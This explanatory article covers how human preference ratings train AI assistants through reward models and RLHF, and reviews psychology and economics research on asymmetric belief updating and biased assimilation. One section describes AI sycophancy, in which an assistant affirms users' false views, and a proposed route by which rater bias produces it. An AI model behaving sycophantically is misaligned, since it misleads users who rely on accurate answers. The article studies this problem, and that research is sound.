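# Asymmetric belief updating and motivated reasoning in human feedback on AI outputs

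## How human ratings train AI systems, and how beliefs should respond to evidence

Asymmetric belief updating is the tendency to change a belief more in response to evidence pointing one way than to equally strong evidence pointing the other way. For example, someone might hear two equally good arguments, one for a view and one against it, and become more convinced of the view. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or judges evidence.

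Companies train AI assistants (chat programs built on large language models) partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an AI answer is recorded, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A rater who discounts disagreement may rate answers higher when they repeat what the rater already thinks, and training may then pass that preference on to the assistant. Judging whether this happens requires knowing how ratings become a training signal and how far a belief should move in response to evidence.

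### From ratings to a trained assistant

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model simply continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method for turning the model into an assistant. Developers start by training it on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those preferences. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

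Suppose a rater is shown two answers to the prompt "Why can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" Answer A is that the wall is thousands of kilometres long and so stands out from the land around it. Answer B is that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, because it is far too narrow. The rater picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference comparison. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people often find them easier and make them more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out.

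The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To connect that number with the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. The formula can also convert raters' choices into a difference in scores. If two thirds of raters choose answer A about the Great Wall, the difference that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

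Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as they can. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if two points below. This is logistic regression on differences in score. Adding five points to both answers would change nothing, so a score is not an absolute measure of quality. The formula also has no term for the rater's reasons. A rater who chose answer A because it was better written leaves the same record as one who chose it because he had always believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon.

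The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if raters usually prefer answer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that one number per answer can represent only preferences of this kind. Real raters' preferences may not be transitive.

In the last step the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the features of high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the assistant towards whatever odd text happens to score well, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore maximise

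average score − β × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved from those it started with. A large β keeps the assistant close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score.

Two other methods need fewer steps. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, without further training of the assistant. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the assistant directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods still use the raters' preferences as their signal.

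Developers of the leading models do not publish their full training procedures, so it is harder to say how much of a present-day assistant comes from human ratings. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the recipe, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process that also includes training with verifiable rewards, on tasks such as arithmetic or coding where a program can check the answer. Another AI system may also supply the preference labels in place of human raters. A bias in human raters would thus affect one part of training, chiefly the part that shapes style and manner and settles questions that no program can check.

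### Bayes' rule with two weights

Bayes' rule says how confident a person should be in a claim after seeing new evidence. It takes its simplest form in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: zero at 50%, positive above it, negative below. The rule is then an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + evidence strength

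Evidence strength is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a test gives the right verdict two times in three. A positive verdict is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its strength is log 2, about 0.69. A negative verdict has a strength of −0.69. (The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same scale, with a difference in scores where Bayes' rule has log-odds.)

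Log-odds also matter because measuring belief changes in percentage points can make an unbiased person look biased. If someone is already 90% sure of the claim, a positive verdict should raise her confidence to about 95%, and an equally strong negative verdict should lower it to about 82%. She moves roughly five percentage points in one direction and eight in the other, but the two changes are the same size in log-odds because she gave the verdicts equal weight.

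To describe people who depart from the rule, one puts a weight on each kind of evidence:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (weight for × strength of the evidence for) − (weight against × strength of the evidence against)

with both strengths written as positive numbers. For a Bayesian both weights equal 1. If both are below 1 the person moves in the right direction but too little, which psychologists call conservatism. If the weights differ, the updating is asymmetric. A person can be conservative and asymmetric at once, and *Managing Self-Confidence*, a set of experiments on what people believe about their own abilities, found just this combination. *Managing Self-Confidence* reports that subjects gave positive feedback more weight than negative and also updated too little overall, and that both biases were much weaker in a control experiment where the subjects' self-image was not at stake.

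The following figures are invented for illustration. Each person starts at 50% and sees verdicts from the test that is right two times in three.

| Person | Weight for | Weight against | After one verdict for | After one for and one against | After ten for and ten against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Conservative only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Conservative and asymmetric | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65% | 57% | 94% |

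The 57% comes from adding and subtracting log-odds, starting at zero. The verdict in favour adds 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62, and the verdict against subtracts 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.35. The result is about 0.28, which corresponds to odds of about 1.32 to 1 and a probability of about 57%. The Bayesian adds 0.69, then subtracts 0.69, and returns to 50%.

Two opposing verdicts leave a gap of only seven points, but the gap grows as verdicts accumulate. After ten verdicts on each side, the asymmetric person is 94% certain, although the evidence should have left everybody undecided. Conservatism alone, however strong, never does this, because equally weighted verdicts cancel when the evidence is balanced. After a single favourable verdict, however, the person with the weights 0.9 and 0.5 is at 65%, closer to the Bayesian than the merely conservative person is, so an experimenter who showed people only favourable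 evidence would miss the problem.

The weights describe what a person does with evidence. They are silent on the cause.

### Welcome evidence and expected evidence

A person may give more weight to evidence for a claim because she wants it to be true or because she already believes it. The first is the good-news effect, a form of asymmetric updating. The second is confirmation bias, which can occur whether or not the belief is welcome. People tend to confuse the two because wanting and believing often coincide, but a patient waiting for test results may want a claim to be true, believe it, both, or neither.

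| | The result fits what the patient expected | The result contradicts what the patient expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Welcome result** | She expects a clear result and gets one | She expects bad results and gets a clear one |
| **Unwelcome result** | She expects bad results and gets them | She expects a clear result and gets bad results |

The good-news effect would lead patients to give more weight to the results in the upper row, while confirmation bias would lead them to give more to those in the left-hand column. Both biases favour a clear result that the patient expected and count against a bad result that she did not, so researchers cannot distinguish the biases from these two cases. They can use the other two, where the biases have opposite effects. For example, if a patient expects a bad result and gets one, confirmation bias would increase the weight she gives it and the good-news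 effect would reduce it.

The worked example above is also such a test. A person who thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true has no belief to confirm. If she gives the first verdict less weight when it goes against the claim, something other than her prior belief must be the cause.

In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) tested all four combinations of welcome or unwelcome and confirming or disconfirming evidence. Before the 2016 United States presidential election, they asked 900 people online which candidate they wanted to win and, on a slider from 0 to 100, which they believed would win. They recruited so that about half wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. The largest such group was 314 people who wanted Donald Trump to win and expected Hillary Clinton to. For them, polls favouring Clinton were confirming but unwelcome, and polls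 favouring Trump were welcome but disconfirming. Each participant read a randomly assigned passage about polls favouring one candidate, then moved the slider again.

Among the 811 participants in the analysis, people moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls also matched what they expected. They also moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectation, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. This was probably because many participants had started near the end of the slider and had little room to become more certain. When Tappin and colleagues kept only the 370 people with moderate initial confidence, the difference between confirming and disconfirming polls became statistically negligible (median movements of 1.8 and 2.0 points), while the difference between welcome and unwelcome polls remained (3.1 against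 0.7).

The experiment is good evidence that the two biases can occur separately, and in this case the bias followed what people wanted to happen. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias. Slider movements don't directly measure changes in log-odds, and the exact strength of a short passage about polls as evidence is unknown, so the two weights can't be calculated from the results. An election forecast is also an unusual belief, because people care intensely about the outcome but may have little attachment to the forecast itself. People may update differently on opinions they have defended in public for years.

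### Sycophancy, and the chain in question

The distinction also applies to AI answers. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is convinced her business will fail, and it replies "yes, probably". This is an agreeing answer, meaning one that supports a belief the rater holds or the user has stated, but it is also unwelcome news. She will rate the answer higher if confirmation bias governs her rating, and lower if the good-news effect does.

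Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it by averaging how strongly an assistant's answers endorse the user's view on prompts where that view is false. The question about the Great Wall is an example of an implied view, because it assumes the wall is visible from the Moon. The paper excludes errors unrelated to the user's view. An assistant that tells everyone the wall is visible from the Moon, including people who have no opinion about it, is wrong but not sycophantic. Some researchers also use the word for flattery and uncritical emotional support.

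The suspected route from human belief to sycophantic assistant has five links:

1. People give more weight to evidence that is welcome, or that fits what they already believe, than to equally strong evidence on the other side.
2. They do the same with what an AI assistant tells them.
3. When they rate answers, an answer that agrees with them therefore earns an agreement bonus, which is extra score for agreeing with a belief while the quality of the answer stays the same.
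4. A reward model trained on those ratings reproduces the bonus.
5. An assistant trained to score highly on that reward model affirms its users' views more often, false ones included.

Researchers have studied some of these links much more closely than others. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) provides a kind of direct evidence for the third, finding that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. But the links are separate, and one can hold while another fails. A rater might favour agreeing answers because she likes courtesy, while still updating her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The assistant could then become sycophantic without any asymmetric updating. The first three links also concern the rater's beliefs, whereas the fifth concerns the user's. The rater and the user are the same person when a user rates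 her own conversation, but they are usually different people when a paid annotator judges an answer to somebody else's question.

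## Evidence that people update more on good news than on bad news

Researchers have looked for the good-news effect in two main ways. Psychologists mostly ask people how likely they are to suffer misfortunes such as cancer or burglary, then tell them how common those misfortunes are. Economists mostly give people hints of known reliability about their own intelligence or looks, then measure how much each hint changes their beliefs. The psychologists' results are more consistent, but critics argue that their task can make an unbiased person look optimistic.

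### The life-events task

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) introduced a task in which a participant estimates how likely she is to experience an unpleasant event, such as a robbery, in her lifetime. She then sees the base rate, which is the average likelihood for people in her population. After doing this for 80 events, she estimates each likelihood again. A base rate of 30% for robbery is good news if she first estimated her own risk at 40%, and bad news if she estimated it at 20%. Her update is the number of percentage points she moved towards the base rate, and the researchers compare the average update after good news with the average after bad news.

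Sharot and colleagues found that 79% of their participants updated more after good news. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) found that their 27 participants changed their estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points after good news and 6.5 after bad news. This one-point difference is small, but it was fairly consistent across participants, at about half the standard deviation of the difference from person to person (Cohen's d = 0.48).

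### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the task produces this pattern by itself. They objected, among other things, to how researchers sort trials into good and bad news. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of robbery at 10%, because she lives on a quiet street, and believes that the average person's risk is 40%. She then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news for her, since robbery is rarer than she thought. By her own estimates, her odds (1 to 9) were one sixth of the average person's (2 to 3). One sixth of the new average odds (3 to 7) is 1 to 14, so she should lower her estimate from 10% to about 7%. But the researchers compare the 30% with her 10%, count the trial as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. They record her correct response as a three-point move in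 the wrong direction, which lowers the average update for bad news.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by also asking participants to estimate the average person's risk and sorting the trials by that estimate. Measuring updates in percentage points still causes a further problem. In an invented example, everyone learns that the average risk is 30%. Some people had expected 20% and others 40%, so the news surprised them all equally. Each person also has private reasons to think that her own odds are half the average person's, the same, or double, and she follows Bayes' rule by keeping that proportion when her estimate of the average changes.

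| Her own odds, compared with the average person's | Bad news (she expected an average of 20%) | Good news (she expected an average of 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.1% to 17.6%, a move of 6.5 points | 25.0% to 17.6%, a move of 7.4 points |
| The same | 20% to 30%, a move of 10 points | 40% to 30%, a move of 10 points |
| Double | 33.3% to 46.2%, a move of 12.8 points | 57.1% to 46.2%, a move of 11.0 points |

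None of the people in the table is biased, but they seem to favour good news if they think themselves safer than average and bad news if they think themselves at greater risk. The gap in the top row is 0.8 points, not much smaller than the 1.1 points that Kuzmanovic and Rigoux measured in real people. When Shah and colleagues simulated rational agents who mostly considered themselves safer than average, the agents appeared optimistic.

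The original task also used only unpleasant events, for which good news always means a lower number. Anything that makes people lower estimates more readily than they raise them will therefore look like optimism. One way to check is to ask about pleasant events, where good news means a higher number. If the effect is an artefact, people should look pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* singles out this prediction as crucial to the critics' case. Shah and colleagues found this apparent pessimism, and concluded from their five experiments that there was no evidence of a real bias.

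### The reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered each objection with different data. To answer the objection about how trials are sorted, they pointed to two earlier studies that had asked participants about the average person's risk as well as their own. The good-news effect remained in both studies when the researchers sorted trials by participants' estimates of the average person's risk. Garrett and Sharot said this was because the usual method misclassifies only a few trials.

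Garrett and Sharot then compared 32 participants from one of those studies with a Bayesian who started from the same estimates. The participants departed further from the Bayesian after bad news than after good news. They also objected that Shah and colleagues had built their conclusion into the simulation by making 93% of the agents think themselves safer than average. The agents' odds averaged 0.70 times the average person's, while the real participants' averaged 1.12 times, close to the middle row of the table, where no false asymmetry arises.

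That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because an average of ratios doesn't reliably show how most people see themselves. If one person thinks her odds are half the average and another thinks hers are double, the mean ratio is 1.25, even though the two views are equal and opposite. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux reported a mean ratio of about 1.55, but their participants considered themselves safer than average in 56% of trials.

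Kuzmanovic and Rigoux gave a stronger answer to the objection. They asked participants for both estimates, so they could calculate the update that Bayes' rule required on every trial. A rational person with the same starting estimates would have moved 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad. The artefact would therefore have produced larger updates after bad news, the opposite of what participants did, so it cannot have caused their behaviour. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also fitted a simpler model, in which people correct some fraction of their error about the average risk, and correct less of it the more they think they differ from the average person. In this model the fraction was 0.81 after good news and 0.69 after bad.

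This is good evidence that participants in that experiment treated the two kinds of news differently, but not that they did so out of hope. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux invented the base rates so that good and bad news would be equally frequent and equally surprising. As a result, the figures participants saw averaged 34% when the news was good and 59% when it was bad. The higher figures may have been harder to believe for misfortunes such as cancer and car theft. None of the participants doubted the figures in general, but 60% said afterwards that some of them seemed odd. It would have been sensible for participants to update less on figures they had reason to distrust.

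Garrett and Sharot argued that the apparent pessimism about pleasant events was itself an artefact of the mostly low base rates that Shah and colleagues had used. When the true figure is low, a person who guesses too high can be wrong by much more than one who guesses too low, and so has more room to update. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved a random part of the way to the base rate. In all 1,000 simulated experiments with Shah and colleagues' base rates, these participants looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones. When the base rates centred on the middle of the scale, a false asymmetry appeared in 5% of the simulations, about the rate expected by chance.

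They then ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, such as discovering a new song or arguing with a relative. They surveyed 227 people to get the base rates, chose events whose rates centred on 50%, and gave the task to a separate group of 142 people. For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved them 8.7 and 7.8 points. Good news meant lowering the estimate for an unpleasant event but raising it for a pleasant one, so a greater readiness to lower estimates than to raise them could not alone explain both results.

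But this experiment did not ask participants about the average person's risk, so the researchers could still have sorted some trials wrongly. Someone who expects more pleasant events than the average person would create the same false impression as the woman on the quiet street. Garrett and Sharot's result also describes only people without signs of depression, because they excluded 56 of the 200 people they recruited whose questionnaire answers suggested depression. Earlier research had linked depression to an absence of the bias.

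By this point, both sides accepted that the life-events task can produce an asymmetry in people who have no bias, but they disagreed about whether it had done so in the original experiments.

### The dispute over neutral events

A direct way to test whether hope causes the asymmetry is to ask about events that nobody minds either way, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. There is then no good or bad news, so any asymmetry must come from something else. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered studies of this kind, with 300 people in total. Participants still updated asymmetrically, changing their estimates more when an event was less likely than they had thought. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret. They took both findings as signs that the standard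 methods were unsound.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed this on several grounds. Burton and colleagues had used base rates averaging about 30%, which left people more room to lower their estimates than to raise them. They had only about seven neutral trials per person in each direction, where earlier studies had 20 to 40. Their main statistical model also allowed people to differ in how much they updated overall, but not in how asymmetric they were. Such a model treats many answers from one unusually asymmetric person as independent evidence, which makes false positives more likely. Burton and colleagues had chosen it because the fuller model did not converge.

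Burton and colleagues left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their pooled results. Garrett and Sharot added it back, then collected new data from 100 people, this time using base rates between 10% and 70% and a response scale with the same midpoint. The table gives the results of the four secondary analyses. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real asymmetry, and researchers conventionally count values below 0.05 as significant.

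| What the analysis compares for upward and downward news | Burton's four experiments pooled (500 people) | Garrett and Sharot's new data (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Points moved per point of error | p = 0.07 | No difference (p = 0.67) |
| Actual update divided by the Bayesian update | p = 0.06 | More updating upwards (p = 0.002) |
| Learning rate, calculated for each trial | p = 0.06 | More updating upwards (p = 0.001) |
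| Bayesian update minus actual update | p = 0.001 | Same direction as Burton (p = 0.004) |

The main analysis of the new data also found no asymmetry, whether or not the model allowed the asymmetry to vary between people. This makes it less likely that a well-designed life-events task produces an asymmetry by itself. The new study had its own weakness, however, because Garrett and Sharot, unlike Burton and colleagues, did not preregister it.

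The table also supports part of Burton and colleagues' complaint. From the same 100 people's answers, one method found no asymmetry, two found an upward one and one found an effect that Garrett and Sharot describe as matching Burton's. Garrett and Sharot think the last three methods are unsuitable as Burton and colleagues applied them. But the comparison with a Bayesian resembles the one they had themselves used in 2017 to defend the good-news effect. About a quarter of the neutral trials would also have changed groups if they had sorted them by the estimate of the average person's likelihood, which is hardly a small number. (Leaving those trials out did not change the main result.)

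Researchers could test these explanations together in one experiment that includes pleasant, unpleasant and neutral events, centres the base rates on the scale, and asks participants to estimate the average person's risk. Each study so far has dealt with some of the difficulties. Together, the studies make it likely that people update more on good news than on bad news about their own future, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

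### Experiments with signals of known strength

Much of this dispute arises because nobody knows how much a base rate should change a person's estimate of her own risk. Economists avoid the problem by setting the strength of the evidence. In a typical experiment, people take an intelligence test and estimate the probability that they scored in the top half. They then receive a signal that is correct with a known probability, such as three times in four, and give a new estimate. After several signals, the researcher compares their estimates with those that Bayes' rule requires.

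The researcher converts the beliefs to log-odds and uses regression to find the weights for good and bad signals that best reproduce them. The regression usually also includes a multiplier on the old log-odds, so that the researcher can separate the good-news effect from confirmation bias. The multiplier equals 1 for a Bayesian. If it is above 1, people's beliefs become more extreme in whichever direction they already lean, which is a form of confirmation bias. If it is below 1, people give too little weight to what they believed before.

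In the experiment reported in *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and Rosenblat found that people gave more weight to good news about their own ability than to bad news. Subjects gave roughly full weight to their earlier beliefs, so confirmation bias is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. Many subjects also preferred not to learn about their ability, and lower confidence made people more likely to avoid the information.

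Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants estimated which of ten ranks they held and received signals that were either good or bad news. After good news, they updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they took little account of the signal's strength, and their responses were much harder to predict. In a neutral control task, the signal's direction made no difference. However, the asymmetry appeared for beauty but not for intelligence, which does not fit well with the idea that people protect their self-image in general.

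In a more recent preregistered experiment, Kozakiewicz measured how people interpret signals. Participants thought good signals were 10 percentage points more likely than bad ones to be informative, a relative increase of 18%. The control condition showed no asymmetry, and the difference between conditions was statistically significant. This suggests one way the effect could arise, since someone who believes a bad signal is probably noise has a reason to ignore it.

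Experimenters cannot assign ability at random, which weakens many experiments on it. Cleverer people receive more good signals about their intelligence and may also handle probabilities differently. A researcher who compares responses to good and bad signals may therefore be comparing different kinds of people.

### No asymmetry for money

Barron's experiment in *Belief updating*, first circulated as a discussion paper in 2016, avoided this weakness by using coloured balls. A computer chose one of two urns, one holding five blue balls and three red, the other five red and three blue. Participants knew the chance that the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They then saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time and with replacement, and after each draw they stated how likely they thought it was that the urn was the mostly blue one.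 For some participants the mostly blue urn was worth £10 and the other 10p, so a blue ball was good news. For the rest, both urns were worth 10p.

If a participant knows that an urn has a one in six chance of being mostly blue and then draws a blue ball, her odds should go from 1:5 to 1:3, making her 25% confident that the urn is mostly blue. If she starts at five in six and draws a red ball, she should end up 75% confident that it is mostly blue, and so 25% confident that it is mostly red. Because the two situations are mirror images, even a person who ignores Bayes' rule should give the same probability for mostly blue in the first case as for mostly red in the second, provided she treats good and bad news alike. Someone who favours good news, here a blue ball, would answer above 25% in the first case and below 25% in the second.

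Barron's 222 participants in London and Berlin showed no such difference. None of the 45 comparisons between mirror-image or otherwise equivalent situations was significant at the 5% level. In the regressions, the weights for blue and red did not differ significantly in any group, and both were close to the Bayesian value of 1. Individuals varied widely in how strongly they responded to evidence overall, but the difference between a person's two weights was usually near zero, so the average result was not due to large groups of optimists and pessimists offsetting each other.

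A participant who would win £10 if the urn was blue had a reason to understate her confidence in blue. The experiment also paid for accuracy, so by overstating the chance of red she could secure some money if she didn't win the £10. Barron measured this hedging in a separate task, where participants knew the true probabilities, and corrected for it. The result was the same with and without the correction, and similar when he included the 18% of participants he had excluded for often updating their beliefs in the wrong direction. The sums were small, but Coutts raised the stakes as high as $80 and found no sign that their size mattered.

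### The opposite asymmetry

In *Good news and bad news are still news* (2018), Coutts compared how participants updated when the outcome reflected on them, when it affected their earnings, and when they had no reason to care about it. They updated asymmetrically and too little in all three settings. According to Barron, they gave more weight to bad news. The order of the signals affected the asymmetry, and Coutts describes this effect as a new variation of confirmation bias.

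Coutts found the same pattern whether or not participants had something personal at stake. That similarity matters more than the direction of the pattern, because it rules out the explanation that people are harsh judges of themselves. He might have drawn that conclusion if he had tested only the personal setting. Studies that find a good-news effect without a neutral comparison call for the same caution. This is less of a concern for Möbius and colleagues, Eil and Rao, and Kozakiewicz, who all found that the effect weakened or disappeared when participants had nothing personal at stake.

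In the economics literature, Barron counted three papers that found people give more weight to good news, three that found they give more weight to bad news, and four besides his own that found no asymmetry. He also cites a 2019 review by Daniel Benjamin that judged the evidence very mixed. Psychologists were close to a consensus that the effect exists, with Shah and colleagues as the notable exception. Counting papers ignores their size and quality, but the economists' results clearly do not support a universal bias.

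Barron looked for a feature that distinguished the experiments that found a good-news effect from the others. The subject of the belief partly did so. Experiments in which only money was at stake generally found no effect, while experiments on beliefs about oneself gave mixed results. Differences in the signals did not explain the disagreement, because results varied even among experiments with two possible states and two possible signals. Whether participants formed their own starting beliefs or received them from the experimenter also made no consistent difference.

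### Climate forecasts and the pandemic

Two further sets of results suggest that the effect also depends on circumstances. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) adapted the life-events task to harms from climate change, using scientific projections in place of base rates. They divided each update by the person's initial error so that larger errors would not count for more. In their first study, with 109 people, participants updated slightly more on bad news, but the difference was not significant (d = −0.13). In the second, with 604 people, there was a small good-news effect (d = 0.16). About 47% of people gave more weight to good news, 33% gave more weight to bad news, and 20% weighted them equally.

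Kube and colleagues attribute the different results to sample size, since a small study can easily miss a small effect. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals for the effect do not overlap (−0.31 to 0.06 in the first study and 0.08 to 0.24 in the second). The studies seem to have differed somewhat in what they measured or whom they tested, though both samples were mostly young, female and well educated. Even if the second result is taken at face value, a third of people updated more on bad news, on a subject where almost everybody would prefer good news.

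Researchers in France used the original task to test 30 people in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. They retested 28 of them early in the pandemic and recruited further groups of about 30 in spring 2020, May 2021 and June 2022. eLife's *Positive outlooks* reports that people showed a strong good-news effect before and after the pandemic but weighed good and bad news more evenly during it. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* attributes the change more to how people dealt with an uncertain future than to a weaker wish for good news. This explanation is tentative because the groups were small. But if the bias weakens in a crisis, it is not a fixed property of how people process evidence, and an average measured in calm conditions may not apply in others.

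### Raters with and without a personal stake

The good-news effect is best supported for news about people's own future risks, looks and, less consistently, abilities. It can also extend to public events that people care about strongly, as it did for the voters in Tappin and colleagues' election experiment. It is weakest when people stand only to win or lose a modest sum, and most of the neutral controls showed little or no asymmetry.

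These experiments therefore give little reason to expect a good-news effect when a paid annotator compares two answers about the tides or the syntax of a programming language. She has no stake in which answer is true. Her pay is unlikely to create one, given the results for money, and it does not normally depend on the facts of the answer. If she still favours the answer that agrees with her, a more likely cause is that she already believes it, or that she dislikes having been wrong. Most of the experiments here were not designed to detect either cause.

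An ordinary user who rates an answer about her own symptoms, her essay or her chances of promotion is much closer to the participants who did show the effect. Developers who collect ratings from both groups should not assume that a bias measured in one will appear in the other. The size of the bias is also hard to carry over from the life-events studies, which measured it in percentage points of estimated risk. A rater chooses between two answers, and when they are otherwise close, a small difference in how convincing she finds them could decide her choice.

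## Evidence that people discount what contradicts their prior views

A rater comparing two AI answers usually has to decide which is better rather than estimate a risk, often on a question she already has a view about. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly by giving people evidence for and against something they believe and asking them to rate the quality of each piece. People tend to give higher ratings to the evidence they agree with, a tendency called biased assimilation.

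### Marking studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, asked students to judge research on whether the death penalty deters murder. From a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates, they selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

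For each study, the students saw the finding, then details of the method, some criticisms and the replies to them. They rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and compared the new ratings with the original ones.

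| How convincing people found each study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study that found a deterrent effect | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| The study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Advantage of the study they agreed with | 3.2 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Ratings of how well the studies had been done followed the same pattern. In 1979, supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated the one they agreed with 1.8 points higher. In 2014 the gaps were 3.2 and 2.8 points. Such a close match after 35 years, in a different population, makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke.

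Neither experiment included people without an opinion, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from generosity towards the study that supported participants' views rather than harshness towards the one that contradicted them. Some harshness may be reasonable, since a study that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to be wrong. Lord and colleagues chose students with strong views, so the gap would probably be smaller among raters chosen without regard to their opinions.

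### Unequal scrutiny as a stopping rule

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept confirming evidence "at face value" and examine disconfirming evidence critically. On this account, someone who agrees with an argument checks it quickly, sees nothing wrong and accepts it, while someone who disagrees keeps searching until she finds a flaw.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this idea in experiments published in 1992. In one, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people that a drop of saliva on a test strip would reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. People examined an unwelcome result for longer and held it to a higher standard before accepting it. In another experiment, people formed an opinion of a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News,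 those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) tested whether people also discount arguments that contradict their prior views. They recruited 54 students whose opinions they had surveyed some weeks earlier, and showed them 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. The opposing argument was that it should stay because a person sentenced to death will never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it.

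On five of the seven issues, students with strong views rated arguments against their own position about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. Later, the students had three minutes to list whatever came to mind about one conclusion on each issue. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion listed more objections to it than those who agreed. The other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, showed no significant differences. Students with moderate views also tended to rate arguments they agreed with as stronger. This tendency appeared for all 14 arguments but was significant for only four.

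Edwards and Smith explain the results with a model in which reading an argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches her memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever she finds lowers her rating. She doesn't do this search when the argument fits her beliefs.

On three issues, the students listed significantly more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about arguments they agreed with, and the difference was nearly significant on a fourth. If people rated opposing arguments lower simply because they remember more material on their own side, the numbers should be equal. Kunda (1990) had proposed that people search for support for the conclusion they prefer, and Edwards and Smith point out that this too predicts equal numbers of thoughts, as well as equal reading times. The lists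 are imperfect evidence, because the students wrote them after rating the arguments and may have been justifying those ratings. The reading times are better evidence on this point, since the computer recorded them before each rating.

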